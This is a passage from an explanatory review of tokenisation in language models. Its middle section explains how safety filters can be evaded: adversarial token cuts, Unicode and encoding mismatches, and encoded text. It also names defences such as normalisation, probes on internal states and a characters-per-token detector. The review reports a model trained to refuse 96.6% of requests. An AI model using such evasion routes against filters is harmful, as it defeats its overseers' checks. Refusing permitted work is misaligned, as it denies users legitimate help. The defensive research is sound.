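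The two studies tested different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether better models cope better. Zheng and colleagues left every letter in place, so a capable model can use what it knows about its tokens to recover the word. Altıntaş and colleagues changed the letters, so the model also has to work out what the writer meant. A model thus depends on its usual tokenisation much less than one would expect, given that it was trained with only one tokenisation of each text. The choice of tokeniser still has a measurable effect, especially when the tokeniser includes normalisation, but for most kinds of altered text the differences between tokenisers are smaller than the loss of performance common to all of them.

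### Training with varied cuts

A developer can also prepare a model for unfamiliar tokens by varying how words are split during training. Kudo's subword regularisation does this by sampling a new split from Unigram's probabilities each time a word appears. BPE has no such probabilities, so in 2020 Provilkov and others proposed BPE-dropout, which randomly skips merges while encoding the training text. For example, "lowest" becomes l-o-w-est if the tokeniser skips the merge of "l" and "o", or low-es-t if it skips the merge of "es" and "t".

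The strength of BPE-dropout is hard to control. Steger and colleagues encoded one sentence about the meaning of "revolution" 50,000 times with Llama 3's tokeniser. Skipping 25% of merges added an average of three cuts, while skipping 50% added 22. The method also produces some ways of splitting a text much more often than others.

StochasTok, a newer method by Sims and others, encodes the text normally, then repeatedly picks a token at random and splits it in two. This gives direct control over the number of extra cuts, but it cannot produce every split. For example, it cannot split "revolution" into re-vol-ution if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore developed Uniform-K, which picks uniformly at random from all tokenisations of the whole text that differ from the usual one by a set amount.

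They compared the methods by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which of four words ends in "o".

| Cuts during fine-tuning | Accuracy with usual tokens | Accuracy with random cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens only | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok, 1 extra cut per 10 tokens | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok, 1 extra cut per 2 tokens | 94.8% | 94.3% |
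| Uniform-K, 1 extra cut per 10 tokens | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| Uniform-K, 1 extra cut per 2 tokens | 96.2% | 95.6% |

Training with varied cuts almost eliminated the loss without lowering accuracy on ordinary text. It also gave different cuts of the same word more similar internal vectors, especially in later layers. The model was less robust to deliberately chosen cuts. When a program searched for the cuts most likely to produce a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.6% after fine-tuning with Uniform-K. Such searches also matter for text filters, because the string a filter checks is the same whichever cuts an attacker chooses.

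Even examples in the prompt can help a model handle unfamiliar tokens. When given ten solved spelling questions in ordinary tokens, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 70.3% of questions that were split into tokens at random. Accuracy rose to 81.7% when the examples were also split at random. The gains on general tests were smaller, at most about five percentage points.

Varying the cuts doesn't increase the computation needed to run the finished model, but it makes the training sequences longer. One extra cut for every two tokens makes a text 50% longer in tokens. Varying the cuts from the start of training can also reduce the model's quality. Steger and colleagues trained a model with 50 million parameters this way, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 29.8 to 53.1. Some increase is unavoidable, because the model also has to predict where the random cuts will fall. The model's accuracy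 also dropped, from 37.8% to 33.0% on school science and from 84.8% to 83.0% on a grammar test.

Steger and colleagues suggest avoiding much of this problem by varying only how the questions are split into tokens during fine-tuning and leaving the answers in ordinary tokens. They recommend varied splits for fine-tuning in general, but their fine-tuning experiments covered only short questions about letters and words and did not test longer written answers.

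Training with varied cuts also did not reliably help the small model with changed text. On the questions by Altıntaş and colleagues, encoded normally, it scored 36.2% after this training and 37.5% after ordinary training. Varied cuts raised accuracy from 29% to 41% on typos that replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, but lowered it from 59% to 41% on contractions. Each of these results comes from only about 40 questions, and the model's overall accuracy was not far above chance.

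## Why a text filter and the model behind it can read the same message differently

A text filter decides whether to block a message, but it often works from a different representation of the text than the model does. The filter may compare characters while the model processes tokens, or it may use its own tokeniser. Even with the same tokens, a filter and a model can interpret a message differently if they were trained differently.

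### Four places for a check

| Check | What it reads | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The characters or bytes of the message | A banned word is always stored in the same way |
| Separate classifier | Tokens from its own tokeniser | It understands the message about as well as the model does |
| Refusals learned in training | The model's own tokens | The training examples resemble what users will write |
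| Output check | The reply, as text or tokens | Anything harmful is recognisable in the reply |

A word list takes the least computation of any text filter, but it ignores context. A separate classifier is a second model trained on labelled examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one trained on 1.19 million examples to label requests and replies as safe, controversial or unsafe. It is built on Qwen3 models, so it presumably splits text into tokens exactly as they do. When it protects most other models, the classifier and the model receive different tokens for the same message.

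A model can refuse a request without a separate filter, because the same network interprets the request and decides whether to answer. A check on the model's output doesn't depend on how the user wrote the request, but it can only act once the model has started to reply.

### The condition for failure

Suppose F(x) is the filter's decision on message x, and M(x) is what the model takes the message to mean. The filter fails when two messages x and y satisfy

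$$M(x)=M(y)\quad\text{but}\quad F(x)\neq F(y)$$

The two standard encodings of "café" are a harmless example. A plain string comparison treats them as different, so a word list that contains only the five-byte version misses the six-byte one. A model trained on both will probably treat them as the same word. Researchers have shown that attackers can use such mismatches to evade filters.

A filter may also make the opposite error, blocking an innocent message because it treats two messages with different meanings as the same. Many of the defences below make the filter ignore more differences, so they tend to reduce missed messages but increase false alarms.

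### Normalising the text

Converting both the message and the word list to NFC, the composed Unicode form, solves the "café" problem. The Unicode Consortium recommends that every comparison visible to users behave as if the program had done this. The conversion takes very little computation, because most text is already in NFC and needs only a quick check.

Joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised. If one piece of a message ends in "cafe" and the next begins with a combining accent, each piece is in NFC but the whole is not. A filter that receives text in pieces therefore has to normalise again around each join.

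The stronger form, NFKC, also removes distinctions such as superscripts and ligatures. The Consortium prefers it for identifiers, such as usernames, where security is a concern. For ordinary messages, a developer can apply NFKC to a copy that only the filter reads. The model still receives the user's superscripts and fractions, though the filter can't distinguish them from plain digits. NFKC can also make a character up to eleven times longer in UTF-8, so a program should check the text's length after conversion.

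None of these forms merges look-alike letters from different scripts. For that, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) defines a "skeleton" for each string. Leaving aside the extra steps for right-to-left scripts, a program calculates it as follows:

1. Convert the string to NFD, the decomposed form.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its listed prototype. For example, "œ" becomes "o" and "e", and the digit "1" becomes a small "l".
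4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts about 6,565 characters in the list of prototypes and reports that the list and NFKC treat 31 characters differently. A filter that uses both can therefore get different results depending on which it applies first.

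The Unicode Consortium warns that the test may be "overly inclusive". Many ordinary words have look-alikes in another script ("circle" can be imitated entirely in Cyrillic letters), so a filter that flagged all of them would flag a lot of normal English and Russian. The method works better for comparing a new username with existing ones, or a word in a message with a fixed list. Even then, merging "1" with "l" can produce accidental matches in product codes. Skeletons would also make poor input for a classifier trained on normal text.

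Removing invisible characters from the text a model receives would damage legitimate writing that depends on them. In Persian, a zero-width character distinguishes "a letter" from "names of", and the usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs another zero-width character. A filter can remove these characters from its own copy of the text with little harm.

### Reading the model's tokens or internal states

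A filter can receive the same token IDs as the model instead of encoding the text again. It then works with the same token boundaries and can distinguish a reserved marker from an imitation typed by the user. But token IDs are meaningless to a classifier with a different vocabulary, so the developer has to build the filter around the model's tokeniser and replace the filter if the tokeniser changes.

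A filter can also read the vectors inside the model. The simplest version is a linear probe, which gives each position t a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot\psi_t+b)$$

Here ψ_t contains the model's vectors at that position from one or more layers, w and b are learned, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already calculated the vectors, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained such probes at Anthropic. They averaged the scores over several neighbouring tokens during training so that one odd token would not mark a whole conversation as harmful.

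*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a more elaborate version that learns how much weight to give each layer at each position. Some variants also carry information forward from earlier tokens. With a model of 122 billion parameters, it added 0.82% to 2.26% to the total response time. On text requests to a smaller model, its average F1 score was 0.836, which approached that of separate guard models. F1 combines precision P (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful messages that the filter flags):

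$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Such a filter should be less sensitive to unfamiliar tokens, because models often combine the pieces of a word in their early layers. Two ways of splitting a word may therefore lead to similar vectors by the time the filter reads them. Neither study measured how much of its filter's performance comes from this. Such a filter must also be trained for each model, and running it requires access to the model's internal states.

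Cunningham and colleagues use a probe to screen all traffic and send suspicious conversations to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of it, while an earlier system flagged 0.38%. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of traffic. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a filter for more subjects would probably flag more.

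Another possible defence is to train the filter on varied segmentations. The developer splits each training example in several ways and keeps the same label, so that the classifier learns to give the same answer for all of them. Steger and colleagues found that varied segmentations made their models more robust but also made the training sequences longer. They did not test safety filters, so the benefit for filters is plausible but uncertain.

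### Checking the reply

Checking a model's output after every token can stop a bad reply early, but often means judging an incomplete sentence. A check at the end has the full context, but by then the user may have read the reply. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking each sentence while the model writes the next one and displaying only sentences that have passed, so the user sees the text slightly later.

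A classifier can check every token of a reply without starting again from the beginning each time. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) adds a small output layer to a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Each position in the model depends only on earlier text, so a single pass produces a verdict on every partial reply. The verdict can change as the reply continues, which matters because a reply may begin with a refusal and then give the harmful information anyway.

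Some replies can be recognised as harmful only when read with the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced separate checks of the request and the reply with one classifier that reads both. It cost about 50% more to run. Paid testers found two serious failures in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced only about four failures, so chance could explain much of the difference. The stronger argument for the change is that the new classifier can judge a reply in light of the request, which an output-only check can't do.

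### Counting characters per token

Encoded text contains unusual letter sequences, so a BPE tokeniser splits it into shorter tokens than it uses for ordinary English. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this difference as a filter. It divides the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens and flags the message if the result is below a threshold. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, one English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. An encoded version of the same length takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

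The method needs no training and adds negligible computation, because the software has to tokenise the message anyway. The researchers, who work at the software company JFrog, tested it on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and on five encoded versions of each prompt.

| Tokeniser | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |
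| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

Zychlinski and Kainan do not report false alarms separately, but their figures imply that the filter wrongly flagged at most about 2% of ordinary prompts. For each tokeniser, accuracy was identical on four of the five kinds of encoding, which suggests that the filter caught practically all of those messages and that the remaining errors were the same false alarms each time. If so, it wrongly flagged between 0.4% (Llama 3.2) and 1.2% (Gemma 3) of ordinary prompts and caught over 99% of messages in the fifth encoding.

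Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when encoded messages are rare. If a service receives a million messages, 1,000 of them encoded, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% means the filter would flag about 8,000 ordinary messages along with the 1,000 encoded ones. Some of the encoded messages would also be innocent, such as data a programmer wants to convert. The method is therefore better suited to choosing messages for a closer check than to blocking them.

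Program code and numbers are likely to cause more trouble than the English test suggests, and none of the seven datasets is a collection of code. The sum "2 + 2 = 4" has nine characters and takes seven tokens with GPT-4o, which is 1.3 characters per token, far below the threshold of 2.92. Qwen's tokeniser gives every digit its own token, so a long number averages 1 character per token. Even OpenAI's example sentence "tiktoken is great!" averages 3, barely above the threshold.

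The filter also wrongly flags ordinary Chinese and Arabic text, which has few characters per token. It would flag OpenAI's Japanese birthday greeting too, which has nine characters in eight tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan propose adding GPT-2's tokeniser to recognise such scripts. It often splits one of their characters across several tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character by itself. Decoded separately, the tokens therefore produce more characters than the original text contains, whereas for English the two counts are equal. The filter can then exempt these scripts, which would spare their speakers the false alarms but also remove this protection. Zychlinski and Kainan do not test encoded text in those scripts.

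Languages in the Latin alphabet can have the same problem if the tokeniser cuts their words into many pieces. When the space is missing from the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı", Llama 3.2's tokeniser uses four tokens for nine letters. That is an average of 2.25 letters per token, so an ordinary typo falls below the threshold of 2.71. A second tokeniser that separates scripts would probably not help here. A developer would need to measure false alarms for each language and perhaps set separate thresholds.

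Finally, a long message may contain only a short encoded passage, which hardly changes the average. The researchers suggest checking a sliding window of five tokens, but give only one example and no error rates. False alarms would probably be more frequent than for whole messages, because a message of 100 tokens has 96 such windows, and any of them might contain an unusual name or a web address.

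### How much of the gap is due to tokenisation?

One view is that tokenisation is a main cause. A model learns to refuse from examples in ordinary tokens, so it may not refuse the same request in unfamiliar tokens, even if it understands the request. The glitch-token repairs by Tang and colleagues made unsafe responses much rarer without changing the text of the requests, which is good evidence that tokens can matter by themselves. However, glitch tokens are an extreme case, and most unusual messages contain none.

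The opposing view is that safety training generalises poorly to any unusual wording, so a better tokeniser would not close the gap. In support, Cunningham and colleagues found failures in which the words were ordinary and the meaning depended on context. Zychlinski and Kainan, whose method relies on tokenisation, also say that a filter and a model can disagree because they learned from different data. In experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues, reading single bytes gave little protection against the most unusual text, though those experiments measured knowledge and the models had no safety training.

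Filters also classify text differently when all of them can process it easily. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a model trained to give safer answers. One automated judge rated 98.1% of its replies safe, while another rated only 86.5% safe. Qwen3Guard's F1 score on one English test was 91.4 out of 100 when "controversial" counted as unsafe, and 76.0 when it counted as safe. On another test, counting it as safe gave the higher score. Some apparent misreadings may therefore come from different rules about what counts as unsafe.

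A filter's results across languages do not depend on script in any simple way. On one set of prompts, the largest version of Qwen3Guard scored 92.1 in English, 91.3 in Japanese and 88.4 in Arabic, but only 75.3 in Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet. The model's training data included about as many Indonesian prompts as Japanese or Arabic ones. Differences in how people labelled the test prompts may partly explain the lower score.

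On balance, the evidence favours poor generalisation as the broader cause, with tokenisation making some cases worse. None of these studies tested this directly by training otherwise identical models with different tokenisers, giving them the same safety training, and comparing their refusals on both reworded and differently encoded requests. Broader safety training can also lead to excessive refusals, because a model can score well by refusing almost everything. When the Qwen team rewarded a small model only for safe answers, its refusal rate on a test made up mostly of harmful requests rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing brought the rate down to 5.3%, but also lowered the share of answers that the judges rated safe.

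## Vocabulary size, language mix and the number of tokens a text needs

A larger vocabulary shortens token sequences, which saves computation and lets more text fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. But every entry adds a row to both the embedding matrix and the output matrix, and most added entries are rare strings that the model has few chances to learn about.

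Language model vocabularies have grown. Schaeffer and Koyejo give about 50,000 entries for GPT-2 (2019), 128,000 for Llama 3 (2024) and 262,000 for Gemma 3 (2025).

As a vocabulary grows, each added entry saves fewer tokens. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, disabled 90% of the Llama 3 tokeniser's vocabulary, leaving roughly 12,800 entries. English text then averaged 3.71 bytes per token, compared with 4.57 for the full vocabulary. The full vocabulary has ten times as many entries but reduces the number of tokens by only 19%.

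Whether that is worthwhile depends on the model's size. Llama 3.1 8B has about 7 billion parameters in its layers. Going from 12,800 entries to 128,000 adds about 470 million multiplications each time the model scores the next token, which is 7% more computation per token. With 19% fewer tokens, the total computation for a given text falls by about 13%. In a model with 300 million parameters in its layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the same change adds 38% per token, so the total rises by about 12%. These estimates leave out attention, which needs less computation when sequences are shorter.

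### Why some languages need more tokens

The number of tokens in a text is its length in bytes divided by the average number of bytes per token. The length in bytes depends on UTF-8. Limisiewicz and colleagues compared 1,000 English sentences with their translations and found that French takes 1.2 times as many bytes as English, Vietnamese 1.4, Arabic 1.6, Russian 2.0 and Hindi 2.6. If every byte were a token, the token counts would have the same ratios.

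Merges can make up for much of the difference, because BPE joins whatever is frequent in the text it learns from. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 4 averaged 7.37 bytes per token for Hindi and 4.53 for English. Combining the two studies suggests that a Hindi translation needs about 1.6 times as many tokens as the English original, rather than 2.6 times. The estimate is rough because the studies used different texts.

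Oriya, spoken mainly in the Indian state of Odisha, does much worse. Its letters take three bytes each in UTF-8, as Hindi's do, but Llama 4's tokeniser averages only 1.58 bytes per token on Oriya text, or almost two tokens per letter. The likely cause is that the text Meta used to build the vocabulary contained much less Oriya than Hindi.

In an experiment by Rana and colleagues, the text used to build a tokeniser strongly affected how many tokens Santali, another Indian language, required. A tokeniser built from 1 gigabyte of multilingual text used 13.02 tokens per Santali word, while one built from 10 gigabytes used 3.60. The smaller sample presumably contained hardly any Santali, which left few of the language's letter sequences frequent enough to merge.

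Pre-tokenisation can also increase the number of tokens a language needs. When Rana and colleagues switched from GPT-2's splitting pattern to Llama 4's, tokens per word fell from 3.47 to 1.36 in Hindi and from 6.53 to 2.07 in Tamil, while English stayed at about 1.3. This is probably because GPT-2's pattern groups only characters that Unicode classes as letters. Many vowels in Indian scripts are written as signs attached to a consonant. Unicode classes these signs as marks, so the pattern splits words at them.

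Researchers first measured these differences systematically in 2023. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite Petrov and others, who found that some languages need up to fifteen times as many tokens as others to express the same content. They also cite Ahia and others, who found that speakers of such languages pay more for commercial models and get poorer results.

Newer tokenisers have narrowed the gap for widely used languages. Erdogan and colleagues compared OpenAI's tokenisers from GPT-2 to GPT-5 with that of XLM-RoBERTa, a model built for about 100 languages. On Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, most of the OpenAI tokenisers produced several times as many tokens per character as XLM-RoBERTa's, but the newest came much closer. On German, French and Spanish, even the older ones produced about as many tokens per character as XLM-RoBERTa's.

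Languages with less text online still need many tokens per word. The table shows the number for three recent tokenisers and for MUTANT-Indic, which Rana and colleagues designed for Indian languages.

| Language | Gemma 3 | GPT-OSS | Llama 4 | MUTANT-Indic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.12 |
| Hindi | 1.47 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.23 |
| Bengali | 1.69 | 2.41 | 2.93 | 1.74 |
| Tamil | 2.50 | 3.18 | 5.87 | 2.12 |
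| Oriya | 4.42 | 6.26 | 10.51 | 1.65 |
| Santali | 5.16 | 13.01 | 9.04 | 3.72 |

Words are longer in some languages than in others, so the table is better for comparing tokenisers than for comparing languages. The Santali figures also come from only about 1,000 lines of text. GPT-OSS's tokeniser averaged 1.03 bytes per token on that text, so it encoded almost every byte separately.

*Comparative Analysis of Tokenization Algorithms for Low-Resource Language Dzongkha* (Wangchuk and Gonsalves, 2025), a small study of Bhutan's national language, found a similar gap. Its Unigram tokeniser, built from 27 million characters of Dzongkha text, needed only about a ninth as many tokens as GPT-4o's. A multilingual tokeniser could not easily match this, because a tokeniser for a single language can use its whole vocabulary for that language.

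### What a new tokeniser did to the price of Claude

Companies usually charge by the token, so a new tokeniser can change the price of processing a text even if the price per token stays the same. This happened in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokeniser. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the same input could take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content.

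Willison, a software developer, found a wider range. The model's system prompt took 7,335 tokens instead of 5,039, or 1.46 times as many, while a 30-page PDF took 1.08 times as many. Anthropic kept the price at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so Willison expected the new model to cost around 40% more. His estimate fits English prompts like the one he tested, but not every document.

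Claude Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Willison quotes in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), its tokeniser splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's. Willison counted the tokens in three versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his counts and the regular price of both models, $3 per million input tokens. Each pair of figures gives Sonnet 4.6 first and Sonnet 5 second.

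| Version | Tokens | Cost of reading it 1,000 times | Whole copies in a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,356 → 3,341 | $7.07 → $10.02 | 424 → 299 |
| Spanish | 3,572 → 4,747 | $10.72 → $14.24 | 279 → 210 |
| Chinese | 3,334 → 3,360 | $10.00 → $10.08 | 299 → 297 |

Sonnet 5 has a context window of a million tokens, so the last column also shows how much text fits into it. An English speaker pays 42% more than before for the same text and can fit about 30% less of it into the window. Replies cost $15 per million tokens, and the new tokeniser also splits them into more tokens. Until the end of August, an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens more than offset the increase, even in English.

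The new tokeniser also made token counts more equal across the three languages. A text in Chinese used to need 42% more tokens than in English and now needs about 1% more. The difference shrank because English now needs more tokens, while Chinese needs as many as before. A ratio between languages therefore doesn't show whether the number of tokens has fallen for any of them.

In the passages Willison quotes, Anthropic gives only one reason for the change, which is that it "improves how the model processes text". The company does not say there how large the new vocabulary is, what text was used to build it, or which tasks improved. A Python file took 1.27 times as many tokens with Sonnet 5, so the increase affected code as well as English and Spanish, but hardly affected Chinese. Anthropic may have removed long entries in Latin letters from the vocabulary, or its splitting pattern may now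 cut text in Latin letters into smaller chunks. Token counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### A vocabulary for Indian languages

Rana and colleagues at the Indian company Krutrim tried to reduce the number of tokens that text in Indian languages needs without increasing the number for English. They chose how much text in each script to include so that each script would get a planned share of the vocabulary's 200,000 entries. Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, made up 23% of the text and 21% of the resulting vocabulary.

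The researchers also tried building a separate tokeniser for each script and merging the vocabularies, but this worked less well. The merged tokeniser used 1.55 tokens per Hindi word, compared with 1.23 for the one built from all the text together.

As in SuperBPE, merges could cross spaces only in a second stage, which added the last 20,000 entries. English gained only from this stage, since after the first it still took 1.33 tokens per word, about the same as with Llama 4. Oriya's full improvement came in the first stage, which suggests that the choice of training text and splitting pattern mattered most for the languages that had been worst off.

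MUTANT-Indic used on average 39.5% fewer tokens per word than Llama 4's tokeniser across 22 Indian languages, English and code. Rana and colleagues did not test it on other languages. Russian or Chinese text would probably need more tokens than with a more general tokeniser, because entries for Indian languages fill part of the vocabulary that could otherwise hold Russian or Chinese entries.

The researchers trained two models of about 1 billion parameters with the same amount of computation, one using Llama 4's tokeniser and the other using MUTANT-Indic. Both models averaged 27.9% on English tests. On tests in Indian languages, the model with Llama 4's tokeniser averaged 38.8% and the one with MUTANT-Indic averaged 39.4%. Both scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, so some of these tests could hardly have detected a difference.

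Rana and colleagues also report that the model with MUTANT-Indic produced output 44% faster, which they attribute to shorter sequences. But they give the speed in tokens per second, and packing more text into each token should raise words per second, not tokens per second. The 44% is therefore hard to interpret, although the reduction in token counts is clear.

### Do fewer tokens give better answers?

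The evidence that fewer tokens lead to better answers is mixed. SuperBPE raised test scores, but the setting with the fewest tokens did not give the largest gain. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite a study by Goldman and others, which found that tokenisers tend to give better results when they compress text more. They also cite an earlier study by Schmidt and others, which found no such relationship in 54 training runs with 18 versions of a tokeniser.

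Comparisons between languages are especially difficult. Rust and others found in 2021 that replacing a multilingual tokeniser with one made for a single language improved results for almost every task and language, which suggests that splitting words too finely does some harm. But a language that needs many tokens usually also has little text in the model's training data, and Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that the shortage of text may be the real cause of poor results in such studies.

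Their own experiment avoids that problem by varying the number of bytes per token directly. They trained English models that read bytes and, like Dauncey and Wattenhofer's, group them into segments for the main part of the network. They varied the average segment length, which changed the number of segments without changing the vocabulary.

In one comparison, a model with 3.3 billion parameters used 4-byte segments, and a model with 6.7 billion used 8-byte segments. The larger model needed about twice as much computation per segment but processed half as many segments, so both used similar computation for the same text. The smaller model scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, and the larger one scored 68.6%.

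Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that shorter segments help because they give the model more steps of computation for each passage. Using fewer tokens reduces the compute needed to run a model of a given size, but the model also does less processing of the text. A developer can use the saved compute for a larger model or more training, which may or may not improve the answers.

### Comparing tokenisers with bits per byte

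Researchers usually compare models by their prediction loss on new text, but the average loss per token depends on the tokeniser. A model that writes whole words makes fewer and harder predictions than one that writes letters. Bits per byte avoids this, because a text's length in bytes is the same for every tokeniser. For a text of B bytes and N tokens with a total loss of L bits,

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L}{B}=\frac{N}{B}\times\frac{L}{N}$$

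The measure is therefore tokens per byte times bits per token. Many papers describe it as independent of the tokeniser, which Schaeffer and Koyejo's comparison of untrained models disproves. With a vocabulary of V equally probable entries, such a model needs log₂ V bits per token, so it scores

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{N}{B}\,\log_2 V$$

As the vocabulary grows, the first factor falls and the second rises. On English web text, the two changes do not cancel out:

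| Vocabulary size | Tokens per byte | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 24,114 | 0.222 | 14.56 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.197 | 20 | 3.93 |

The score is lowest at about 24,000 entries. None of these models has learned anything, so the difference comes from what the tokeniser has learned about the language. A uniform model over bytes needs 32 bits for " the" with its leading space, while one with 24,114 entries needs 14.56 bits if the string is a single token. A tokeniser that had learned nothing and simply cut text into pairs of bytes would need 65,536 entries and 16 bits per token. It would produce half as many tokens as there are bytes, so the score would be 8 bits per byte, the same as for the byte model.

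The best vocabulary size also depends on the text. It was about 8,300 for program code, 27,000 for French and 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, the score had no clear minimum even at a million entries. For Hindi, the best size was only 504, probably because Schaeffer and Koyejo used GPT-2's splitting pattern. Their figures imply that increasing the vocabulary from 504 to 262,144 entries raised the average only from 3.5 to 4.0 bytes per token, which is consistent with the pattern cutting most Hindi words into short chunks.

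They compared bits per byte with test scores in trained models that Meister released in 2026. These models had the same layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but used 85 different tokenisers. If fewer bits per byte meant better performance, the two measures would have a strong negative correlation.

| Test | Correlation between bits per byte and score |
|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | +0.02 |
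| MBPP (programming) | −0.22 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −0.28 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.30 |

Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The scores are noisy, since training the same configuration twice gives noticeably different results. But Schaeffer and Koyejo estimate that a perfect measure could still have reached a correlation of at least 0.5 on every test, so noise doesn't fully explain the weak correlations.

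Part of the explanation is that bits per byte measures how probable the exact text of an answer is, whereas a multiple-choice test depends only on which option is most probable. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.001 and the other three a total of 0.001. The correct answer then takes about 10 bits, of which about 9 are for writing any of the four options and 1 is for choosing the right one. With another tokeniser, the model might give all four options twice the probability. The correct answer would take one bit less, but the model would choose the same option. In 49 trained models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenisers came from the bits for writing any of the options, which have no effect on accuracy.

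Limisiewicz replied that researchers should measure bits per byte on new text from the model's training mixture, not on the test questions. This has some support, since bits per byte measured that way had a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores. But the correlation was +0.11 for BLiMP, and bits per byte on multilingual text had a correlation of +0.36 with MBPP scores, which is in the wrong direction because lower bits per byte should go with higher scores. So bits per byte can be a useful early indicator for some tasks, but a small difference between two tokenisers is weak evidence that one will give better answers.

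### Why no measure is neutral

It would be convenient to have a measure with three properties:

- With a given tokeniser, only a model that predicts the true probabilities gets the best average score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenisers split it.
- All untrained models get the same score.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all three properties if two tokenisers lead untrained models to make different predictions. Call the tokenisers A and B, and suppose that the untrained model with A happens to predict the true probabilities of texts exactly. Suppose a second model also uses A but copies the predictions of the untrained model with B. By the first property, the untrained model with A must beat this copy. By the second, the copy must score the same as the untrained model with B. The untrained model with A therefore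 beats the untrained model with B, which contradicts the third property.

Bits per byte has the first two properties, so it is the right measure for finding which combination of tokeniser and model encodes a text in the fewest bits. Subtracting each untrained model's score would instead measure how much each model has improved since the start of training. The adjusted score would lack the second property, because two models with identical predictions could get different scores.

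### How large should a vocabulary be?

The choice of measure has affected advice on vocabulary size. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, trained models with 33 million to 3 billion parameters and concluded that larger models need larger vocabularies. They predicted that Meta's Llama 2 70B should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 entries instead of 32,000.

Tao and colleagues subtracted the loss of a simple model based only on token frequencies from the loss per token, and used the result instead of bits per byte. To support this measure, they reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which is equivalent to bits per byte when all models are tested on the same text.

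Schaeffer and Koyejo object that this correlation comes from combining models of different sizes, because larger models do better by both measures. Among models of the same size, where only the vocabulary varies, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. Subtracting the average for each size from both measures reduced the overall correlation to 0.057.

This result concerns the two measures and does not by itself refute the claim that larger models need larger vocabularies. The largest vocabulary in the data, with 96,256 entries, scored best on bits per character for every model size, while the vocabularies that scored best on the measure used by Tao and colleagues had between 10,240 and 48,128 entries.

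A separate objection concerns Tao and colleagues' formula for the best vocabulary size. For a model with 2.87 billion parameters outside the two matrices, the formula gave 35,000 entries, and a model with that vocabulary scored 0.6 points higher on average than one with 32,000. But they trained only one model with each vocabulary, and the formula predicted almost the same loss for both. Schaeffer and Koyejo also found an error in the published code, which divided the vocabulary size by 1,000 in one calculation. Correcting it changed the result to about 20,000. Even this number is very uncertain, because formulas with a best size anywhere from 10,000 to 64,000 fitted the data almost equally well.

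Chung and Kim (2025) give more direct evidence for larger vocabularies in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*. They trained models on the same text with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 entries and measured the loss for whole words, adding up the losses of the pieces if a word was split. For models with 85 million parameters in their layers, the overall loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136 nats as the vocabulary grew (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Accuracy on other tests also improved.

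The improvement came almost entirely from common words. The 2,500 most frequent words make up about three quarters of the text, and the average loss on them fell by about 0.1 nats. On the 20,000 rarest words, the loss rose from 11.183 to 13.399 nats, so the model with the largest vocabulary typically gave such a word about a ninth of the probability. A larger vocabulary can therefore lower the average loss while making the model worse at predicting names and technical terms.

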